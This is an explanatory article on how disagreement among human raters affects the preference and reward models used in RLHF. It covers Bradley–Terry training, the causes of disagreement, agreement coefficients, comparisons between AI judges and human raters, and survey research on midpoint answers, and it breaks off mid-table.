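# Rater disagreement in preference data: dropping contested criteria, down-weighting them, and the effect on accuracy

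## How ratings become a preference model, and why raters disagree

Companies that develop AI language models pay people to compare and rate the models' responses. Developers use records of these judgments, called preference data, to build preference models, which score responses to predict which of two people will prefer. Developers use some preference models only to compare AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a language model to produce responses that a preference model scores highly, and that preference model is called a reward model.

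Raters often disagree, and far more on some matters than on others. For example, they may all want a response to cite evidence but disagree about whether it should take a side. A criterion is one stated quality on which people judge a response, such as whether it cites evidence, and a rubric is a list of criteria. An item is one thing rated, either a response or a pair of responses to the same prompt. A criterion or item is contested when raters' answers differ by more than a stated threshold. Whoever builds the preference model can drop contested material by giving it a weight of zero, or down-weight it by keeping it with less influence.

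### From the rater's screen to a trained model

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries judge AI responses to value-laden prompts. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Suppose response A sets out arguments on both sides and cites pilot schemes, while response B argues that it would help. Participants first ranked four responses, then rated six criteria from -10 to 10. A positive number meant "do this", a negative number meant "avoid this", and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write their own criteria.

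That screen yields two kinds of data. The ranking records a choice between A and B, and the criterion ratings record what people want from any answer to the prompt, without referring to either response. Other projects collect a third kind, a score for each response. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed one such dataset, HelpSteer2, in which three to five raters scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The difference between two responses' scores counts as the preference.

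Developers then aggregate the ratings. If seven of ten raters choose A, they commonly record a hard label that A won. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers also reduce graded ratings to one chosen and one rejected response, which discards the strength of preference. Meta's Llama 2 team instead used the strength of preference to set a margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the other's, but the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

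*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic pipeline, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses implies K(K - 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 training pairs. The team kept all pairs from a prompt together in training because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs as if they were independent.

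The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and response. Most developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model. This model assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength p, and that people choose A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power r gives the usual form:

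P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) - r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Adding 5 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one judgment is

L = -[y log P + (1 - y) log(1 - P)]

with y = 1 if the rater chose A and y = 0 if the rater chose B.

Suppose the untrained scorer gives r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that A wins 69% of the time. If the label is A, the loss is -log 0.69, or 0.37. If the label is B, it is -log 0.31, or 1.17. A training step changes the scores in proportion to P - y, so an A label widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.31, and a B label narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.69.

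Rater disagreement affects how large a score gap the model learns. With the hard label "A won", the loss on this pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so training on that pair alone would keep widening it. With all ten votes in the data, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the observed 70%, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.85. Soft labels train the model on that share directly. After training, the model scores new responses and predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs for which that prediction is right.

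### Learned rewards and rubric scores

A reward model trained on pairs learns from people's choices, which mix together evidence, length and tone, and it contains no list of criteria. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *OpenRubrics* that scalar and pairwise judgments fail to capture the many sides of human preference. With a rubric, a person or an AI judge instead decides which stated criteria a response satisfies, and the score adds those up.

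To score a response against a full list of criteria, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's mean rating by the fourth root of its number of raters. They add these products for the criteria the response satisfies and divide by the highest achievable total. Before the division, a criterion with a mean of 6 from sixteen raters contributes 6 × 2 = 12, only a third more than the 9 contributed by a criterion that a single participant wrote and rated 9.

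One criterion for the basic-income prompt is that the response gives arguments on both sides, and another is that it takes a clear, one-sided stance. The first has a positive mean rating and the second a negative one, so A gains from its balance and B loses by taking a side. Participants did not see each other's written-in criteria, so one person's rating determines whether such a criterion counts for or against a response. Still, in a follow-up study with 982 participants and new responses to 140 prompts, the scores correctly predicted which response a rater preferred a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

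How one can drop a criterion depends on the scorer. In a rubric, one sets the criterion's weight to zero and can trace how every score changes. A reward model trained on overall choices has no such weight, so one can only remove or re-weight pairs and raters and hope that the criterion's influence shrinks.

Researchers can recover an approximate rubric afterwards. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for rubrics that let an AI judge reproduce the predictions of two reward models, one built on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts in OpenAI's policies. The rubric for ordinary users put concrete, usable output above accuracy, while the experts' rubric gave more prominence to factual care and exact instruction-following. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so their preferences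 explain only part of the difference.

### Three sources of disagreement

Some disagreement is plain error or inattention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a rater who scored the same response 47 once and 1 another time on a 100-point scale. The response repeated the user's prompt word for word, and the researchers suspect the rater had not read it carefully when giving it 47. Another person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify this case separately as a non-attitude, meaning that the rater had no preference about the greeting and answered because the form required it. Non-attitudes affect a preference model much as errors do, since the scores hold no information about what the rater values.

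Raters can also disagree because the criterion or task is ambiguous. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Prompts can be ambiguous too. In HelpSteer2, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) also distinguish instructions that leave the answer open from material that lacks the information a rater would need.

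Raters who read carefully and understand the question the same way can still disagree because they want different things. On basic income, one rater thinks a chatbot should leave the conclusion to the user, while another thinks a response without a conclusion is evasive. Raters also have milder differences of taste, such as how long a response should be. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about gold and silver necklaces, answered once in 356 words and once in 53.

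After excluding pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference, Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair. They read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes, often several to a pair. They cited differences over length in 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 38% of the MultiPref cases, underspecified prompts in 22% and 20%, and faults in the responses, which some raters may miss or forgive, in 24% and 14%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than rater error. This is probably right for these datasets, but the researchers assigned the causes themselves, and three of them labelling the same cases agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of just under 0.6).

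Each source of disagreement calls for a different remedy. Retraining raters reduces error but doesn't fix an ambiguous instruction. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, even where the task was the more likely cause. Where raters differ in their values, Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions and a refined rating scheme. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, are warier of this approach. They retell the story of a project that defined television violence so tightly that its coders agreed well, but by a definition few viewers would recognise. It put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. For subjective tasks, Kraus and Kroll would remove as much error as possible and keep the remaining spread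 of answers.

### Telling the sources apart

One round of ratings cannot show whether individual raters are unsure or consistently disagree with each other. Suppose 70% of the votes from a large pool of raters go to A. Every rater might waver and pick A with probability 0.7, or 70% of raters might always pick A and the rest always pick B. Two different raters agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time in either pool, so no measure of agreement between raters can distinguish the two pools.

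Asking the same person twice can help show whether raters disagree because they waver or because they hold different settled views. If they don't rely on memory of their first answer, wavering raters match their own earlier choice 58% of the time, and settled raters match it every time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports showing raters some response pairs again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. Their answers moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Between different raters, the rank correlation was 0.69 for judgments of form but only 0.45 for judgments of meaning. Because individual raters were this consistent, their disagreement over meaning is probably not just carelessness.

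However, repeating a question does not show whether raters disagree because the wording is ambiguous or because their values differ. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repeat test, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. Rewording the question can help separate the two causes. If raters agree once "cites evidence" becomes "names at least one study", the old wording caused the disagreement. If they still disagree but understand the new wording the same way, a difference in values is the better explanation. Interviewing raters about how they read a criterion serves the same purpose.

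Raters can also change their scores when a prompt is reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues took three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning and compared the harm scores each rater gave the two versions. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a request with much the same content in different technical wording. Three pairs are a small sample, though, and some raters may have seen a real difference that the researchers did not.

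Adding raters helps in a more limited way. An observed share of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with ten raters and about 5 with a hundred. A larger pool also shows whether the split follows country, religion or profession. Random error would not produce such a pattern, but ambiguity could, because groups can differ in how they read a word as well as in what they value.

None of this is standard practice. Harvey and colleagues report a count that found 56 of more than 80,000 computational-linguistics papers measured whether raters agreed with themselves. Cost is one reason, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) adds that longer rating work invites carelessness and fatigue. Repetition can also change what it measures. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time. Correlations between raters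 had been below 0.25 in the first round. In the second, these two raters' scores correlated at 0.68, more strongly than either rater's scores did with their own from the first round. They may have come to interpret the task the same way between rounds. If so, the low first-round agreement was largely due to ambiguity, and anyone relying on a naive repeat test would have wrongly blamed unreliable raters.

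### Where one can intervene

The builder of a preference model can act on the criterion, the item, the rater or the prediction.

Hitzig and colleagues made a short version of their rubrics with at most four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. The full rubric for a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal includes a request for relevant Islamic context and another for no religious commentary unless the user asks for it, but the short version leaves out both. Language models did part of the merging and selection, with human review. Selection was based on high ratings and compatibility, not directly on agreement among raters, so a criterion that divides raters can remain if its average rating is high enough.

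The same choice was made about items in the original release of HelpSteer2, which left out pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had to restore those pairs to study them.

Removing raters can change the majority verdict as well as the amount of noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm judgments, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Less consistent raters had scored content as less harmful on average, so the remaining panel was stricter. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

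Finally, one can keep all the data and have the model make no prediction when the two responses' scores are close. Unlike dropping a criterion, this leaves the scores unchanged. There is some support for doing this with rubric scores. Hitzig and colleagues found that predictions were only slightly better than chance when the gap between scores was small and much more reliable when it was large. The approach is harder to justify for reward models trained on pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted about as decisive a winner on pairs that split raters as on pairs where raters agreed, even after training on every individual vote, so a small gap is a poor indicator of disagreement for such models.

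All four interventions also affect whose preferences the model predicts. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Pairwise accuracy was 72.4% for contractors in the training groups and 69.6% for the group left out, while the contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They describe InstructGPT as aligned to a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values at large. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likewise treats a pooled reward as reflecting the population that supplied the data. In the terms of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Bradley–Terry training on pooled data can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule that nobody openly chose for combining many people's preferences into one ranking. Dropping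 and down-weighting both change that rule, so comparing them requires checking whose preferences the predictions match as well as how accurate they are.

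## Measuring disagreement criterion by criterion

Anyone who wants to drop or down-weight contested criteria first needs a measure of how far raters disagree on each one. Suppose five people rate three criteria for the basic-income prompt on the scale that Hitzig and colleagues used, from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this):

| Criterion | Ratings | Mean | Variance | Share of minority signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
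| C1: cites evidence | 6, 7, 5, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 0.40 | 0% |
| C2: takes a clear stance | 8, 8, 8, -8, -8 | 1.6 | 61.44 | 40% |
| C3: is brief | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0% |

The variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. On C2, three ratings lie 6.4 points above the mean and two lie 9.6 points below it, so the variance is (3 × 6.4² + 2 × 9.6²) / 5 = 61.44. Statisticians who treat the five people as a sample from a larger group divide by 4 instead, which gives 0.5, 76.8 and 0.2 for the three criteria. The last column shows the share of ratings with the less common sign.

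People mildly favour brevity (C3), but nobody has a mild opinion about taking a clear stance (C2), even though the two criteria have almost the same mean. The C2 rating nearest to its mean of 1.6 is 6.4 points away. Ignoring signs, the C2 ratings average 8, the highest of the three criteria. A scorer that uses the means would therefore give a small positive weight to the criterion people care about most, and would reward responses for taking a clear stance, which two of the five people want to avoid.

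The variance and the share of minority signs can also lead to different criteria being classed as contested. Ratings of 10, 10, 10, 2 and 2 have a variance of 15.36 but no minority sign, because all five raters want the criterion met and differ only over how much it matters. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, -1 and -1 have a variance of 0.96, but 40% of them have the minority sign. With a variance threshold of 10, for example, only the first set would count as contested, while with a 20% threshold on minority signs, only the second would. Both measures are rough with five raters, since one changed answer can move the share of minority signs by 20 percentage points.

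### Whether a response meets a criterion, and whether the criterion matters

The ratings in the table record what people want from a response, not whether a particular response provides it. All five raters may agree that response B takes a clear stance on basic income but split three to two over whether it should. They may also all want evidence but disagree about whether response A's mention of pilot schemes counts as citing evidence.

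When a criterion describes a fault, graders can easily confuse whether the response meets the criterion with whether the response is good. A grading prompt in *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of rubrics, uses the example "Is overly verbose". Under the prompt's instructions, the AI grader must mark this criterion as not met if a response is concise, even though being concise makes the response better. Without that instruction, two graders with the same opinion of a response could return opposite verdicts.

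Projects measure a criterion's importance in several ways. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of financial and legal questions, an expert gives each criterion a whole-number weight from -10 to 10, and a second expert marks whether they agree with it. A "disagree" does not show whether the second expert objects to the criterion's wording or to the sign or size of its weight. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, uses weights from -3 to 3. Neither benchmark allows a weight of 0, so whoever writes a criterion must decide whether it counts for or against a response.

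Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each chapter. Supervisors therefore can't call everything very important, but they also can't say that a criterion should count against a thesis. The researchers measured disagreement over each weight with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This measure works for positive weights but not for a scale with negative ratings. On C2 it would be 7.84 / 1.6 = 4.9, and it would grow without limit as the mean approached zero.

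Gursahaney and colleagues also tested whether using the supervisors' weights would bring an AI grader's chapter scores closer to those of human graders. For one criterion, the supervisors' average weight differed from the AI system's default by 16 percentage points. The best set of new weights reduced the average gap between AI and human scores only from 11.18% to 10.85%, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Two human supervisors differed by 4.44% on average. So disagreement over how important each criterion is probably explains little of the gap in this system. The AI grader may have scored the theses differently from the humans on individual criteria, or its scores may have varied too little between criteria for the weights to matter.

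A criterion that everyone values and can judge may still not help to choose between two responses. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that a criterion's points record how much it should count, not how well it separates the responses being compared. For example, if both responses on basic income cite evidence, C1 gives no reason to prefer either.

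### Agreement coefficients

Researchers use agreement coefficients to summarise how consistently raters judge many items. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of rater pairs that give the same answer. If three raters mark a criterion as met and two do not, 4 of the 10 pairs agree, so raw agreement is 40%.

Two raters would sometimes agree even if they answered independently of what they were rating. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

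kappa = (P_o - P_e) / (1 - P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement between the two raters, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level and negative when it is below chance.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives enough detail for a worked example, although neither rater is human. The AI judge Gemini 3 Flash decided whether 100 AI-written chatbot replies were factually accurate, and the researchers compared its verdicts with labels assigned when the replies were written. The judge and the labels agreed that 70 replies were accurate and 17 were inaccurate. The judge accepted 11 replies labelled inaccurate and rejected 2 labelled accurate. Observed agreement is (70 + 17) / 100 = 0.87. The judge called 81% of replies accurate and the labels called 72% accurate, so by chance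 they would agree on "accurate" 0.81 × 0.72 = 58.3% of the time and on "inaccurate" 0.19 × 0.28 = 5.3% of the time. Expected chance agreement, P_e, is the sum of these, 0.636, and kappa is (0.87 - 0.636) / (1 - 0.636) = 0.64.

Fleiss' kappa extends the same formula to three or more raters. P_o becomes the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over items, and P_e is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all ratings. For *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three AI models classify the criteria of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, as factual, procedural or normative. Observed agreement was 0.80 and chance agreement was 0.65, so Fleiss' kappa was 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43.

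On an ordered scale, both of these coefficients count a rating of 7 against 6 as just as serious a disagreement as 7 against -8. Quadratic weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

weighted kappa = 1 - (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the gap between the two ratings, divided by the largest possible gap and then squared. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of educational chatbots, used a four-point scale to compare human and AI ratings on each criterion, so gaps of one, two and three points counted as 1/9, 4/9 and 1. On the scale from -10 to 10, raters on opposite sides of C2 are 16 points apart, which counts as (16/20)² = 0.64. A one-point gap on C1 counts as (1/20)² = 0.0025.

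Weighted and unweighted kappas are not directly comparable. In the same set of chatbot replies, Gemini matched the reference label for helpfulness on 38% of replies and was within one step on 85%, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.63. For factual accuracy, Gemini matched the label on 87% of replies, but the unweighted kappa was almost the same, at 0.64.

Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of raters and several kinds of scale:

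alpha = 1 - D_o / D_e

For numerical ratings, D_o is the average squared gap between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average squared gap between any two ratings in the data. Alpha uses whichever pairs of ratings exist, so it still works when raters have skipped some items.

Alpha can be calculated for the whole three-criterion table by treating each criterion as an item. With five ratings in every row, alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the average variance within a row to the variance of all fifteen ratings, using sample variances. The average within a row is (0.5 + 76.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 25.8 and the overall variance is 27.2, so alpha is 0.05. Without C2, the two variances are 0.35 and 6.7, and alpha rises to 0.95. Someone who saw only the pooled figure of 0.05 might conclude that these raters can't agree on anything, when they agree closely on two of the three criteria.

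The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in numerical ratings that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_residual)

V_raters is the variance from some raters being consistently stricter than others, and V_residual is everything else. Some versions of the coefficient leave out V_raters, so a rater who always scores two points lower does not reduce it. The simplest version, which treats raters as interchangeable, gives 0.07 for the whole table and 0.97 without C2, close to the values of alpha.

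| Coefficient | Number of raters | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Binary or unordered answers |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | Binary or unordered answers, with equally many raters per item |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Two | Ordered scales |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Binary, ordered or numerical ratings, including incomplete data |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numerical ratings, preferably complete |

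### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. Rao and Callison-Burch had an AI judge grade students' chemistry answers and compared its verdicts with those of a human grader. On one criterion, whether the student wrote that elements combine to form compounds, the two agreed on 27 of 29 answers (93.1%), yet kappa was 0. The judge marked the criterion as met in all 29 answers, while the human marked it as unmet in two. A judge that accepts every answer would agree with this human on 27 of 29 by chance, so observed agreement (P_o) equals chance agreement (P_e) and kappa is 0.

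On another criterion, whether the student mentioned a fixed mass of one element, the judge and the human again agreed on 27 of 29 answers, but kappa was 0.47. Based on the reported figures, the difference is due to a single answer that both rejected. With so few rejections, the 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from 0 to 1.

When nearly all responses pass a criterion, a low kappa means that the data contain too few failures to show whether raters can recognise one, so it is not evidence that the criterion is contested. Reporting raw agreement and how often raters gave each answer alongside kappa lets readers spot these cases. Adding responses that clearly fail the criterion would test the raters better.

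Ordered scales have the same problem when the responses are all of similar quality. Suppose raters' scores for any one response have a variance of 0.25. If the variance between responses is 1, the ICC is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. If it is only 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.5, although the raters disagree no more than before.

### One item or many

The variance of 61.44 on C2 comes from ratings for one prompt, about basic income. If a user instead asks which of two laptops to buy, all five people may want the response to take a clear stance. Dropping C2 for every prompt would then discard a criterion that people agree on for some prompts.

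Agreement coefficients have the opposite limitation, because they need several items. Alpha for a single row of the table is 0 for C1, C2 and C3 alike, since the variance within the row is also the total variance. A coefficient summarises how well raters agree on a criterion across many responses, so they can still disagree on particular responses when it is fairly high. The variance or the share of minority signs can identify a split on a single item.

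HealthBench is useful for comparing the two levels because many physicians judged the same criteria on different responses. In the data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments of whether a response met one of 34 criteria. The benchmark also assigns points to criteria, from -10 to 10, but these judgments don't cover whether a criterion deserved its points.

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one response judged on one criterion. They judged the criterion met in 77% of cases, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time. That implies a kappa of a little under 0.4. Disagreement ranged from 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30.0% for those about asking the user for more context.

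The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in whether responses passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, but knowing the criterion does little to help predict whether two physicians will disagree about a particular response. This is a reason to look for contested cases as well as contested criteria.

Some criteria are noticeably more contested than others, even though the criterion explained only 3.9% of the variance on the simplest measure, which records just whether a case split. That share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between criteria, around an average disagreement rate of 23%, so criteria one standard deviation below and above the average would have rates of roughly 15% and 31%. Because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, chance had a large effect on which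 cases split, and this makes the criterion's share look smaller.

Differences in physicians' overall strictness explained 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas call this 2.4% an ICC, which can confuse readers because a low ICC usually means that raters agree poorly. Here it means that the physicians were similarly strict.

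Graders disagreed more often when a prompt lacked information than when the medical question itself was uncertain. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases from prompts that another group of physicians had tagged as ambiguous or lacking context, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Better prompts could therefore reduce some disagreement without dropping any criteria, although these tags explained only about 3% of the variation.

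### Figures for other human raters

HelpSteer2 shows how much an agreement figure can depend on what researchers do with the ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 people in the US score responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. They reported quadratic weighted kappa at three stages:

| Attribute | First ratings | After improvements | After dropping contested responses | Standard deviation of final scores |
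|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 |

The improvements included clearer guidelines, which probably did make raters agree more. But Wang and colleagues also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and where a response had up to five ratings, they kept the three that agreed most. Because of this selection, the later figures overstate how well a new group of raters would agree.

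The last filtering step removed pairs in which raters' helpfulness scores for a response differed by more than two points, about 10% of the data. This raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and by 0.078 for correctness, which is closely correlated with helpfulness (0.94). Kappa rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which vary independently of helpfulness.

Coherence began with the lowest kappa of the five criteria, but raters were no further apart on it than on helpfulness. Its average score was 3.64 out of 4, so most responses were about equally coherent, which lowers kappa. With this coefficient, the variance among raters scoring the same response is roughly (1 - kappa) times the overall variance. In the final data that gives 0.57 × 0.42 = 0.24 for coherence and 0.21 × 1.61 = 0.34 for helpfulness. If the published standard deviations describe scores averaged over raters,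 the two are about equal. Dropping the criteria with the lowest kappas would therefore discard coherence, which a rule based on the spread of ratings for each response would keep.

Wang and colleagues say they chose Cohen's kappa over Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha because individual raters rarely scored the same set of responses. This reason is puzzling because Cohen's kappa was designed for a fixed pair of raters, while the other two treat raters as interchangeable.

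Experts can agree even less when they have to judge commercial promise. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, had technical and business experts score about 300 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. The values of Krippendorff's alpha for two of the three fields were:

| Criterion | Natural language processing | Materials chemistry |
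|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | -0.03 | -0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | -0.08 | -0.02 |
| Need validity | -0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 |

A negative alpha means that experts' scores for the same idea were further apart than two scores picked at random from the whole set. Innovativeness had some of the best agreement of the six criteria, even though it sounds like the most subjective. The experts agreed fairly well about market size in language processing and hardly at all in materials chemistry, so a criterion's reliability in one field may not carry over to another. The materials panel had only four experts, though, so its figures may reflect their particular habits.

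The design may also have lowered some of these values. Experts who found an idea too vague did not score it on the other criteria. Alpha can be calculated with missing scores, but the remaining ideas were probably more alike, which tends to reduce any agreement coefficient. The experts also differed in strictness, especially on need validity and market size.

Hirota and colleagues believe that the experts held different but consistent standards. They found that experts agreed more about which ideas were above average than about exact scores. However, they measured this agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of ideas both experts selected divided by the number that either selected. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33, whereas alpha is 0 at chance, so a Jaccard value higher than alpha is weak evidence of better agreement. An experiment with AI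 judges is stronger evidence for their view. On most criteria, a judge given an expert's own past scores predicted that expert's scores more accurately than a judge given other experts' scores. If the experts had been scoring carelessly, their past scores should not have helped.

### Disagreement between AI judges

For *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on reports written by three AI research systems. The judges gave 2,793 pairs of verdicts on 931 criteria and agreed in 78.5% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.53.

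Agreement was lowest on the least important criteria, at 74.2% for details that would be nice to have, compared with 80.9% for supporting points and 80.8% for core findings. The kappas were 0.48, 0.57 and 0.53, respectively. When the researchers grouped the criteria by keyword, the judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria requiring critical analysis, 14.8% for those requiring a list and 14.3% for those requiring depth. The rate was 36.7% for criteria with a numerical threshold, but that group contained only 30 verdicts. The groups overlap, and keywords are a crude way to classify criteria, so the study does not show that rewording a criterion would improve agreement.

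In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude did not. Much of the disagreement therefore came from Gemini being more lenient, rather than from unrelated differences over particular criteria. Recalibrating one of the judges might reduce it.

People may not split on the same criteria as AI judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), four AI judges scored items from seven datasets on ordered scales. On every dataset, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Their average weighted kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 with one another and from 0.18 to 0.53 with the labels. On the six datasets with several human raters, each rater's kappa with the average of the other raters was between 0.29 and 0.52.

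For answers to everyday questions, agreement was 0.70 among the AI judges and 0.39 among the human raters. For essays by language learners, the humans agreed more than the AI judges, at 0.50 compared with 0.38. AI judges with similar tendencies can agree on a criterion that divides people, so a builder who used only AI judges to find contested criteria could miss some of the most important ones.

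## What a neutral midpoint records

Variance, alpha and weighted kappa treat a rating of 0 as a position halfway between -1 and 1, but the rater may have meant something else. Suppose six people rate "takes a clear stance" on a scale from -10 to 10 and all answer 0. In another group of six, three answer 10 and three answer -10. Both groups have a mean of 0, but the variance is 0 in the first group and 100 in the second.

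A scorer that weights each criterion by its mean rating will give clear stances no weight for either group. That suits the six people who don't care about stances, but for the split group, the builder has in effect dropped a contested criterion without deciding to.

### Five meanings of a middle answer

Even when everyone answers 0, they may not agree. The same mark can stand for at least five different answers, and each calls for different handling:

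| What the rater means | Example | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The two are equal | Responses A and B are equally good | Keep it as evidence that their scores should be close |
| I don't care | A clear stance makes no difference to me | Keep it as a vote for giving the criterion no weight |
| I don't know | I can't tell whether the pilot schemes are real | Treat it as a missing answer |
| It depends | I want a stance on laptops but not on politics | Divide the criterion or ask about each kind of prompt |
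| It doesn't apply | The response makes no factual claims to check | Record it separately from the scores |

Raters may also choose the midpoint despite having a view, because it takes less effort than working out where they stand. Survey researchers call this satisficing.

The midpoint's label affects which of these answers it attracts. Höhne and Krebs (2020), in *Mismatching middle options*, distinguish indifference from ambivalence. The label "neither agree nor disagree" suits people who are neutral or have no position, but it poorly describes ambivalent people, who have both positive and negative feelings. According to *Rating Scales in Survey Research*, respondents may see "neutral", "not sure" and "no opinion" as the same answer, although researchers use "neutral" for a middle position and "no opinion" for the absence of one.

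### Survey experiments on middle and no-opinion options

Survey researchers have studied midpoints since the 1940s, mostly with split-ballot experiments, in which some randomly chosen respondents see a middle option and the others don't. *Middle alternatives revisited* (Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, 2014) reviews this work. In the best-known experiments, published in 1980 and 1981, Stanley Presser and Howard Schuman included or left out middle options such as keeping marijuana laws "the same as now". More people chose the middle option when they could see it, but the balance between the two sides barely changed. The share answering "don't know" differed by 2 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. Two other teams found that the middle option did change the balance, though not in a consistent direction.

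These experiments can't show why people chose the middle, because different reasons produce the same totals. If fewer people take a side when a middle option is available, some of those who chose the middle may be neutral and no longer have to pick a side, while others may have a view but want to save effort.

Sturgis and colleagues therefore asked people what they meant when they chose the midpoint. In 2008, interviewers visited 3,113 people in Britain and asked each of them one of three questions, chosen at random, about the performance of the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain or the merits of genetically modified food. Anyone who chose "neither" then had to say whether they had no opinion or had one that was "right in the middle". People who rejected both descriptions explained their answer in their own words, and coders classified the explanations.

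| Question | People who chose the midpoint | No opinion | Neutral | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 312 | 79% | 18% | 3% |
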